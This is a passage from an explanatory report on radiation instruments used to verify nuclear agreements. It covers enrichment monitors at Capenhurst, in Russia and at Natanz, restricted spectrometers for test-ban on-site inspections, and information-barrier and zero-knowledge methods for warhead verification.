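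Russia let the Americans measure flow at the mixing junction, although flow is sensitive in a centrifuge plant. The location probably made this easier, since the junction contains no centrifuges and the flow through it reveals little about how they perform. Russia also checked and approved the monitors before they were installed, a form of host assurance described in *Certification of U.S. instrumentation in Russian nuclear processing facilities*.

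The instruments could not show whether the highly enriched uranium had come from warheads, because nothing in the pipes indicated its origin. That evidence had to come from visits to the plants that processed the metal from weapons.

Accounts differ on how many sites used the system. *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges* counts four, while the Oak Ridge reports cover three. Four Russian plants took part in the programme, but only those three did any blending. The fourth, Mayak, only converted weapon metal to oxide. Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues describe the equipment at Seversk in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation* (2005) and at Zelenogorsk in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (2005). Deliveries ended in December 2013, almost 15 years after the first monitor started.

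### The enrichment monitor at Natanz

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, so a go/no-go monitor set at 20 per cent would have been useless for enforcing it. In January 2016 the IAEA installed the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) at Iran's Natanz plant. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014), in *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, had built on lessons from CEMO and from an earlier portable instrument used at Capenhurst.

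OLEM counts the same gamma rays but gets the density from pressure and temperature sensors, so it needs no radioactive source. It reports the enrichment as a number. A computer in a sealed cabinet on site calculates and stores the result and sends encrypted data. Inspectors can read the result at the plant. The IAEA also coated the equipment with paint that shows tampering.

The monitor made up for the delay in getting laboratory results. Results from Natanz samples could take three weeks or longer, mainly because the samples had to travel to Austria. The IAEA kept taking some samples because laboratory analysis is more precise.

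OLEM gave inspectors a more exact enrichment measurement than CEMO's yes-or-no result, but it still withheld much of the information operators protect. It sits outside the cascade halls, on pipes that carry the combined gas of many centrifuges, and it doesn't measure flow. Oak Ridge had proposed a flow monitor for enrichment plants, based on the Russian system, in *FEMO, a Flow and Enrichment Monitor for Verifying Compliance*. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* instead describes using the monitor with load cells under the cylinders and accurate weighing of their contents. Weighing shows how much the whole plant produces, which the operator has to declare anyway, but not how much each cascade contributes.

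| | CEMO | Blend Down Monitoring System | OLEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First installed | Capenhurst, 1989 (prototype) | Novouralsk, 1999 | Natanz, 2016 |
| Question | Is the product low-enriched? | Is the plant diluting the uranium? | What is the enrichment? |
| Measured | Uranium-235, gas pressure | Enrichment and uranium-235 flow in three pipes | Uranium-235, gas pressure and temperature |
| Not measured | Flow | Where the uranium came from | Flow |
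| Who received readings | IAEA and Euratom inspectors | American monitors | IAEA, until February 2021 |

The best published accuracy figure for this type of measurement comes from a different device, an advanced enrichment monitor that Los Alamos tested at Capenhurst. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports an accuracy normally better than 1 per cent of the measured value, apart from some unexplained jumps of about 2 per cent. At an enrichment of 4 per cent, a 1 per cent error is 0.04 percentage points. The trial's analysts were less satisfied with the data handling, which was off-line, expensive and very slow.

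Deposits caused the same problem for OLEM. Ely, Guerrero and colleagues explain in *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (2021) that gamma rays from the deposits are indistinguishable from those from the gas, so analysts have to estimate the deposits' share and subtract it. This correction requires a second stage of expert analysis and adds uncertainty.

A prototype successor does this on the spot. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes a sensor with an array of detectors behind two different collimators, shields with openings that restrict each detector's field of view. Gas fills the pipe while deposits line its wall, so the two views contain them in different proportions. For example, one view might register three counts per unit of gas and one per unit of deposit, while the other registers one per unit of either. If the first view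 gives 700 counts and the second 300, the difference of 400 comes from gas alone, so the pipe holds 200 units of gas and 100 of deposit. Researchers were already studying a "two-geometry" method for such pipes in 1989.

PNNL developed the sensor to improve accuracy and reduce cost. It could also make a capability limit easier to apply, because a device that corrects its own readings does not have to send detailed data to outside experts. By January 2026 the prototype had worked in the laboratory and was about to be tested for months at an IAEA centre in Britain, long enough for deposits to build up. Field tests would follow, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026).

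### When the host withdrew its consent

OLEM's clearest success came in July 2019, after Iran decided to exceed the cap. On 8 July, Iran told the IAEA that the product at Natanz was at about 4.5 per cent. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) records that the agency used its monitors the same day to verify enrichment above 3.67 per cent, and also took samples. This was easy to detect, because the gap between 3.67 and 4.5 is about 18 times a measurement error of 1 per cent of the higher figure. The monitor could confirm the breach that day, which the laboratory could not do, but because Iran had announced the violation, the episode does not show how well the monitor would have worked against concealment.

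The records from Capenhurst and Russia include no known attempt to cheat, so they provide much more evidence about reliability and the hosts' tolerance than about the chance of detecting a violation.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's voluntary measures. Under a temporary understanding, the monitors kept running and the IAEA serviced them every three months, but the data stayed in Iran under seal. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that, if Iran returned to the deal, the agency hoped to use the data to reconstruct what had happened. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged IAEA cameras and destroyed some of their data.

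On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the enrichment monitor and the cameras that went beyond its basic safeguards obligations. The agency said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data if the interruption lasted no more than three or four weeks. By then the monitor had been in place for almost six and a half years, and the IAEA had been able to read its data for about five of them.

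Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites by November 2026. It had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which the IAEA had never been able to inspect.

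## Restricted instruments in nuclear-test inspections

The IAEA's monitors at Natanz measured gas in a plant that Iran had declared. Inspectors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would carry their instruments into an area where another state suspects the host of secretly exploding a nuclear weapon. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first. According to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), eight of them had not done so by December 2014: China, Egypt, India, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

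The CTBTO is the organisation in Vienna that prepares the treaty's monitoring system. It cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty takes effect, so the evidence about its instruments comes from the treaty text, equipment tests and exercises.

A worldwide network of stations already records ground tremors, sound waves and airborne radioactivity. It can detect a suspicious tremor without showing whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it, and an inspection is meant to settle the question. Arms Control Association's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* explains that any member could request an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council would have to approve the request within 96 hours. Up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. According to FAS's analysis of the treaty's Protocol, they would have 60 days, which they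 could extend by up to 70.

### The approved list and the check on arrival

The Protocol, which CTBTO (2023) reprints, lets inspectors use only equipment from a list that the members approve at their first conference. The equipment's specifications must account for confidentiality as well as safety. Before an inspection, the CTBTO's technical staff confirm that they have calibrated, maintained and protected the equipment, and they attach seals. The host may check the seals and documents at the border while inspectors watch. It may exclude an item that lacks approval or falls outside the inspection's mandate, but it must admit everything else.

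Under the INF Treaty, a host could reject any item with functions unrelated to the inspection. A host under the test-ban treaty cannot do this at the border, so a government that distrusts an instrument has to object while members are still negotiating the equipment list, perhaps years before an inspection. This helps inspectors, because evidence of an underground test fades quickly. But the host has to get them to the inspection area within 36 hours of their arrival, which leaves little time to search a device for hidden functions.

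The list is still a draft. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes an attempt to update the entries for the early phase of an inspection. The experts considered the entries for cameras and aftershock sensors relatively complete, but thought the equipment for radionuclide surveys and sampling needed considerable development. Until the first conference approves the list, the CTBTO uses it only for testing and training.

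The Protocol also limits when inspectors may use each technique. In the first 25 days they may take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples and listen for aftershocks. They may use ground-penetrating radar and magnetic mapping only in a later phase, and drilling needs separate approval from the Executive Council. On the first overflight, inspectors may carry only binoculars, cameras and location-finding equipment. They need the host's agreement for any further flight, including one with infrared or gamma-ray instruments.

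The host may examine every photograph and measurement, and may keep any photograph that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection. It may also provide the camera operator.

### Managed access

The host has the final say on where inspectors may go. If it refuses access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way. It may shroud equipment and declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, a twentieth of the largest permitted inspection area. Inspectors may set up instruments along the boundary of such a site and look at the open ground inside.

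A radiation detector on the boundary would reveal little about the interior. Caffrey, Alston and colleagues (2018) state in *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System-Integration and Field-Testing Report* that a detector one metre above ground evenly contaminated with caesium-137 gets 90 per cent of its signal from within 68 metres and 99 per cent from within 214 metres. The centre of a square site of 4 square kilometres is a kilometre from the nearest edge, so inspectors would have to enter the site or fly over it to survey its centre.

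The Protocol also lets the host restrict radiation measurements to determining the "presence or absence" of the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection. The host may restrict sample analysis in the same way.

### Seventeen radionuclides

A gamma-ray spectrometer sorts gamma rays by energy. Each radioactive nuclide (a type of atom with a particular nucleus) emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which appear as peaks in the spectrum. A spectrum of debris from nuclear fission may contain more than 100 peaks, and a specialist can recognise many nuclides by looking at the peaks.

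An unrestricted spectrum could therefore reveal more than whether a bomb had gone off. It could show that a site had handled uranium or plutonium, and the relative sizes of the plutonium peaks could indicate whether the material was weapon-grade. At an old test site, debris might provide information about the design of earlier weapons. Researchers are also trying to extract more from such data, as the title of *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) indicates.

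To protect host countries, a working group of the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission agreed to limit gamma-ray measurements in on-site inspections to a list of 17 nuclides, dated January 2012. An earlier American proposal, described in *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, included only seven nuclides in solid debris, plus several gases. In the table below, the half-life is the time in which half of the nuclide decays. A nuclide that forms from a longer-lived parent lasts as long as the parent does.

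| How long the signal lasts | Nuclides on the list, with the half-life that matters |
|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Molybdenum-99 and technetium-99m (2.7 days), tellurium-132 and iodine-132 (3.2 days), iodine-131 (8 days), neodymium-147 (11 days), barium-140 and lanthanum-140 (13 days) |
| Months to a few years | Cerium-141 (33 days), ruthenium-103 (39 days), zirconium-95 and niobium-95 (64 days), cerium-144 and praseodymium-144 (285 days), rhodium-106 (374 days) |
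| Years to decades | Caesium-134 (2.1 years), caesium-137 (30 years) |

All the listed radionuclides except caesium-134 form when uranium or plutonium splits, and they may settle on the ground if an underground explosion leaks. Detecting the short-lived ones shows that the fission was recent. Caesium-137 alone is weak evidence of a recent test at an old test site because it remains there for decades. The range of half-lives also keeps the list useful throughout an inspection. After 130 days, about a quarter of the original zirconium-95 would remain, but only about one part in 75,000 of the iodine-131.

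Measuring caesium-134 helps protect the host from a false alarm. Reactors produce it when neutrons strike ordinary caesium, but nuclear explosions do not. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the radioactivity from caesium-134 was about equal to that from caesium-137. Inspectors who find similar radioactivity from both would therefore suspect a reactor accident instead of a bomb.

Measuring the gases that leak from an underground test doesn't require such a filter. Inspectors chemically separate radioactive xenon from the rest of the sample before measuring it, which probably removes any other information the host might want to hide.

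### What the software hides

The early American paper described two ways of restricting a spectrometer, which could either record only the relevant parts of the spectrum or record all of it and report only the agreed nuclides. Recording less would protect the host better, but three American laboratories chose full recording for Osiris, a spectrometer they built for test-ban inspections.

One advantage of that choice is that the software can correct for overlapping peaks. Iodine-132 has a peak at 667.7 kiloelectronvolts, close to antimony-125's at 671.1. Antimony-125 is not on the list, but the software has to account for its peak to measure the iodine correctly.

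Osiris finds the peaks in the spectrum and matches them to a library of nuclides. A filter then passes on only the results for 17 of them. The operator sees a bar for each, which grows with signal strength and darkens as the identification becomes more certain. The screen also shows three natural background nuclides to show that the detector is working. The computer encrypts the full spectrum before storing it and saves a readable summary.

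The spectrometer the developers adopted in 2016 normally keeps its latest spectrum in memory even when switched off, and another computer could download it. The manufacturer modified the Osiris version to erase the spectrum whenever anyone disconnects the cable to the control computer.

Osiris still reports more than the strictest limit in the Protocol would allow. It gives the quantity of each listed nuclide and the ratio of two caesium isotopes, not just whether each nuclide is present. A host might object to this, but a yes-or-no result would omit the caesium ratio, which could show that the caesium came from a reactor accident rather than a nuclear test.

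### Whether a hidden spectrum hides mistakes

The developers tested Osiris on seven measured spectra and 100 synthetic ones. The synthetic spectra covered four nuclear-explosion scenarios and four lawful ones, such as a reactor accident or old contamination. A specialist with access to the full spectra analysed them separately, and a computer program compared the results. Osiris correctly reported 98.1 per cent of the listed nuclides that were present and wrongly reported 3.8 per cent of those that were absent.

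False detections would be more common than that second figure suggests, because each measurement checks for 17 nuclides. If ten were absent and the errors were independent, the instrument would falsely report at least one of them about a third of the time. Inspectors could catch many of these errors by checking for related nuclides. Barium-140, for example, decays into lanthanum-140, so finding one without the other would be suspicious.

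Errors in the energy scale are harder to notice. If the scale read 1 per cent too high, the peak from caesium-137 at 661.7 kiloelectronvolts would look like iodine-132, and inspectors could mistake decades-old contamination for a sign of fission in the past few weeks. A specialist looking at the full spectrum would see that every peak had shifted. Caffrey and colleagues concede that even experienced specialists could hardly calibrate an instrument like Osiris without a computer's help.

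They therefore automated the calibration, which takes 100 seconds with a small radioactive source. In month-long outdoor tests, the scale drifted by no more than 0.11 kiloelectronvolts, far less than the 6 kiloelectronvolts between the caesium-137 peak and a nearby iodine-132 peak. The summary also lists each expected peak, so inspectors could notice if the other iodine-132 peaks were missing. In 2017 two Osiris instruments in Nevada detected a weak, six-month-old source amid contamination from old nuclear tests.

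These replies deal well with the faults that the developers foresaw. An unexpected fault would be harder to diagnose, like the uranium deposits at Capenhurst, which were hard to diagnose until inspectors examined the detailed readings. Specialists could investigate by decrypting the stored Osiris spectrum, but somebody has to control the key. If the host does, it can refuse to decrypt data that might incriminate it. If the inspectors do, the host must trust them to keep its secrets. Requiring both to agree would protect an innocent host, but a guilty one could still refuse.

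### Kazakhstan, 2008

The CTBTO held its first full-scale exercise in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests. About 200 participants and observers attended, with 50 tons of equipment. In the scenario, a tremor had shaken a fictional state called Arcania, and a neighbour suspected a nuclear test. Wang Jun led the inspectors, and the British expert John Walker led the team playing the host. The inspectors had 23 days to cover 1,000 square kilometres, far fewer than the treaty's maximum of 130 days, and spent 17 days in the field.

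The seismic sensors performed very well, detecting explosions equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite, apparently set off by local people. The radiation equipment was tested less thoroughly. Gamma-ray surveys matched the background that organisers had measured beforehand, but the real Kazakh hosts, possibly with Russian backing, ruled out soil sampling and the analysis of air samples, so the exercise's controllers had to invent the results.

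The dispute over access was more realistic. On 15 September the host team opened an area it had kept closed, but declared a 2-by-2-kilometre restricted site inside it. It also barred inspectors from a strip up to 500 metres wide around three sides of the site and told them which routes to use. Wang accepted the site but argued that the treaty did not allow the extra limits. Walker replied, "Take it or leave it!", and Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day.

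The two teams agreed to an additional flight over the site with gamma-ray equipment. The host team did not allow the inspectors on the ground there, but it accepted an airborne sensor that it could have refused. The flight gave the inspectors radiation data from the middle of the site. Six days later, Walker let Wang view the site from a distance.

The scenario's designers had decided that an earthquake had caused the tremor while Arcania was secretly preparing a nuclear test. Wang called this "very dubious", because the treaty does not cover preparations and he had been looking for signs of an explosion. Walker replied that a real inspection might also find nothing, and that inspectors had to learn to deal with false leads.

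The exercise also exposed gaps in the rules. Participants could not agree whether inspectors who accidentally collected data outside their mandate had to delete everything from that trip or only the excess. A filter like the one in Osiris avoids part of this problem because the inspectors never see the excess. Some states wanted to ban satellite navigation so that inspectors could not record the exact position of sensitive sites, but a ban proved unnecessary. The inspectors used satellite navigation throughout without difficulty, mobile phones already had it, and anyone could find satellite images of such sites online.

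### Jordan, 2014, and Namibia, 2026

The next exercise took place near the Dead Sea in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014. Kimball, in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, put its cost at an estimated $10.3 million, compared with about $6 million, excluding outside contributions, for the 2008 exercise. More than 200 experts used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows. They narrowed nearly 1,000 square kilometres to more than 20 smaller areas and finally to one, where they found relevant radionuclides and signs of an underground explosion. An early version of the Osiris spectrometer took measurements there, and Caffrey and colleagues considered its test successful.

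Walker, who had played the host in 2008, led the evaluation. He provisionally judged that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on the one in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Lassina Zerbo, went much further, calling it "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. The exercise cannot support that claim, because the organisers had planned the evidence the inspectors were supposed to find. A conference summary, *The 2014 Integrated Field Exercise* (2015), reported considerable progress but still described the work as moving equipment "towards operational status".

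The CTBTO originally planned to hold its third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but then moved it to Namibia in 2026. It ran smaller exercises in 2023 and 2024. Nadalut, Fiserova and colleagues report in *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality* that the radiation equipment had become more robust and that the organisation had updated its procedures.

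Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) dates the exercise to 10 October to 20 November. About 250 experts took part, with some 150 tonnes of equipment, the same as in Jordan. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that they were searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. The CTBTO allowed a year to analyse the lessons from Jordan, so the full findings from Namibia may not appear until late 2027.

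### Hosts with something to lose

People playing the host in an exercise can be stubborn, as Walker was, but they have no weapons programme to protect. His team made concessions within days of the dispute. A government that had tested a bomb might let the inspectors leave and accept the political consequences, or keep negotiating until the short-lived nuclides had decayed. The exercises also do not measure how often inspectors would miss a hidden test, since each was a single search for clues the organisers had chosen.

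The published accounts also did not describe an attempt to deceive the restricted spectrometer. One possible method would be to scatter caesium-134 over bomb debris to make it resemble a reactor leak. The full spectrum might expose the trick by showing that the debris lacked other nuclides found in reactor fallout but not on the list, such as silver-110m. The 17 listed nuclides might also expose it if their proportions did not fit a reactor. Laboratory analysis of soil samples could help, but the Protocol lets the host restrict this analysis to relevant products as well.

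The best evidence of how a real host behaves came from unscripted restrictions during the exercise in Kazakhstan. Kazakh officials would not let the inspectors take soil samples or analyse the air, even though the country had no nuclear weapons, was helping the CTBTO voluntarily, and had not been the site of a Soviet test for 19 years.

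## Laboratory tests of instruments that answer only yes or no

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea near Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged the experiment to test whether inspectors could detect nuclear warheads on ships. Nobody had limited what the instruments could record, so the results give some idea of what secrets a host country could reveal to inspectors.

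Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) describe the main American measurement in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*. They placed a germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies precisely, on the missile's launch tube for a total of 24 minutes. It recorded 393 gamma rays per second, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck. They identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons, from the energies of the gamma rays.

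*The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports that the Soviet team searched for neutrons from two helicopters, which flew past the ship at about 30 and 80 metres. Both detected a raised neutron count in the part of the ship that held the missile. This located the warhead, but the team thought that identifying the type of weapon would require a closer inspection.

The American team also tried to work out the warhead's design from its gamma rays. They modelled a plutonium shell inside layers of explosive, uranium and steel, and adjusted the dimensions until the predicted gamma rays matched the measured ones. Many designs matched, with plutonium masses from 3 to 6 kilograms and explosive thicknesses from 3 to 10 centimetres. Fetter and colleagues concluded that such measurements could not reveal sensitive design information if inspectors took them from only a few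 positions and in less than an hour.

A government might be more concerned, because the measurement did reveal some things. A trace of uranium-232 showed that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel. The plutonium appeared to be about 96 per cent plutonium-239, and the team could not fit the data to a design in which uranium directly surrounded the plutonium. Weapon designers, who know which combinations would work, could probably have narrowed the range of possible designs further. As an alternative for concerned hosts, Fetter and colleagues suggested a detector that would collect data only in a few narrow energy bands.

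### Attribute tests and template tests

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that past agreements mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to monitor than warheads. An agreement to dismantle warheads would be harder to verify because inspectors would need to know that the object being dismantled was a real warhead. Otherwise, a host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon.

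The radiation that inspectors could measure to verify an item also reveals secret information about it. The energies of the gamma rays show which materials are present, and the strength of each signal depends on how much material there is and what surrounds it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so they cannot simply show the data to international inspectors.

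Designers have developed two kinds of test. An attribute test checks a few agreed, unclassified properties against thresholds, such as whether a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the item with a reference item that the inspectors already trust. The INF Treaty's neutron benchmark was an early template test, although both sides could see its readings.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds of an attribute test also knows which kinds of cheating will pass. If each warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold was 2, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. A template test could detect the loss, but it requires a trusted reference warhead and a much more revealing measurement.

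### From the detector to the lights

The Trilateral Initiative produced a detailed design for an attribute test. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even if it was still in a classified form. Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for a measurement that could not reveal classified information even if inspectors used it freely. They found none, so they chose attribute tests behind an information barrier. They also decided not to check whether an item came from a warhead, because that would have required trusted warhead templates and raised far greater security concerns.

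The test checked whether the item contained plutonium, whether it had less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (as weapon plutonium does), and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the system would produce the yes-or-no answers.

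The host puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber, where a germanium detector and a neutron counter measure it, preferably at the same time. The germanium detector measures gamma rays, which give the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 nuclei often split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the neutron counter can estimate the mass of plutonium-240 from how often neutrons arrive together. If that mass is 231 grams, and the gamma rays show that 6.6 per cent of the plutonium is plutonium-240, the item contains about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium.

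Computers in a shielded cabinet do this calculation. They have no hard drives, keep the measurements in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and run programs from chips that nobody can rewrite. After the computers compare the results with the thresholds, only the yes-or-no answers pass through a one-way link to the display. The operator controls the system with a few simple switches. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate security device cuts the power, which erases the data.

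Inspectors also need a reason to trust the lights, so the system has an open mode in which they can measure an unclassified sample and see all the data. The measuring computers receive no signal indicating which mode is in use, so a host would find it harder to hide a program that falsified only the secret measurements.

### Tests at Los Alamos and Sarov

American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated one at Los Alamos in June 1999 and showed the other to Russian experts the following summer, when it measured attributes of a classified plutonium item. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* dates the second demonstration to August 2001, but Langner and colleagues place it a year earlier.

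The prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in the secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that the causes took a long time to find. They suggested a one-way link that would show error codes only to the host. Inspectors could not step in as they had at Capenhurst, because the readings were secret. They also could not calibrate the system with items like those they would be checking, because they had no independent way to verify classified items.

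The two governments ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002 without putting the system into use. Shea attributes this to weaker support from the Bush and Putin governments, and he quotes the final report's conclusion that no technical problem stood in the way. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, also considers the loss of political support the biggest problem, but adds that the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment, had no agreed cost estimate, and disagreed about when plutonium would count as permanently removed from weapons use. They had developed the method only for plutonium. Highly enriched uranium would probably have needed a different method. It emits about 3 neutrons per kilogram per second, compared with roughly 60,000 for plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*.

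Russian engineers continued the work and built a system called AVNG at the Sarov nuclear laboratory. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day test in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area and watch videos of the measurements. To make sure the recordings were new, they gave the operators unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. They also telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera".

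The system gave the correct answers for all the samples it measured:

| Plutonium sample | Contains plutonium? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The system correctly assessed a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the testers opened the electronics room during a secure measurement, it shut down as designed.

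These were fairly easy cases. The laboratory had also made a sample that was at both thresholds, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, but the published account of the three days lists no measurement of it. The testers made only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, on an unclassified sample that they had disguised as a classified one. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the system before using it.

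Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes a device that compares measurements with set criteria and reports a pass or fail. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the project was a chance to learn how a state without them could help verify disarmament. The partnership also studied managed access.

### A measurement that never records the secret

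An information barrier briefly holds the secret it protects. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed avoiding this with a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their version, a neutron beam passes through the item and reaches an array of detectors. Dense material blocks more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the interior. To prevent this, before the inspection the host secretly preloads each detector with as many neutron counts as the reference item would block there.

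Suppose that each detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the beam:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Preload | 400 | 700 |
| Count through a matching item | 600 | 300 |
| **Total for a matching item** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Count through a hoax with missing material | 600 | 450 |
| **Total for the hoax** | **1,000** | **1,150** |

A matching item always gives a count of about 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything. A count of 1,000 typically varies randomly by about 32, so the extra 150 behind the hoax would stand out.

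The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If the host preloaded exactly 400 counts, only the 600 from the inspection would vary, typically by about 24 instead of the 32 expected for a total of 1,000. An inspector with enough readings could work out the 600 from this smaller variation. The host prevents this by creating the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies at random.

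A dishonest host might prepare a preload that matches the hoax. To guard against this, the host must present several preloaded arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which array to use with which item. With one reference, one hoax and one false preload, the host has an even chance of getting the pairing it wants. Over five independent rounds, the chance of getting it every time falls to 1 in 32.

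Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, also calculate the risk with more items. If nine of ten items were hoaxes and a wrong pairing had a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice, the host would have a 19 per cent chance (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) of getting through one round.

### The Princeton experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium cover. They used seven detectors filled with gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that triggers a droplet turns it into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain until someone compresses the gel, so the detectors can store a preload without electronics.

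Each exposure lasted about four minutes. The researchers repeated each test ten times and added up the bubbles, for an expected total of 1,191 in each detector. They tested a matching pattern and four altered ones, then calculated how often a matching item would, by chance, differ from the expected totals at least as much as each tested pattern did.

| Change to the pattern | Probability of such a difference by chance |
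|---|---|
| None | 47 per cent |
| Left and right sides swapped | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

The matching pattern produced totals scattered around 1,191, with no sign of the cubes' arrangement. This is good evidence that inspectors can check a secret shape without recording it. The test was weaker at detecting the small substitution. Inspectors would have rejected the altered pattern if the parties had agreed on a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but accepted it at 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeated testing for such cases.

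The researchers used one neutron energy, viewed the objects from one direction, and used no uranium or plutonium. They also based the preloads on only ten measurements of the reference pattern, so small errors in the preloads could gradually reveal information if inspectors checked many items. A host could reduce this risk by measuring the reference more times.

### What a mismatch gives away

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the 2014 proposal and found that the method protects the host only when everything goes well. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. If the item was slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the counts. Tiny misalignments might not show up in one inspection but might together reveal information over many.

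This also makes the equipment harder to test. Inspectors would want to see it reject a fake, but a rejection reveals part of the preload. The reviewers suggested mixing the counts from all the detectors so that nobody could tell which detector each count came from, but they were unsure whether the spread of the counts would still reveal something.

The reviewers also thought the comparison with cryptography soon failed, because a computer can repeat a zero-knowledge proof in seconds, while each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes or hours. They still valued the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors and thought it could improve other kinds of tests.

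### Later experiments with uranium

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a different approach to template tests, using the gamma rays that particular isotopes give off when a beam strikes them. In 2017, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* reported that the method could distinguish stand-ins for real warheads from hoaxes.

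Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used neutrons instead. Their method works because each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The host puts a foil of undisclosed composition in the beam with the item. Inspectors cannot tell how much of the absorption comes from the foil, but they can compare two items by measuring both with the same foil.

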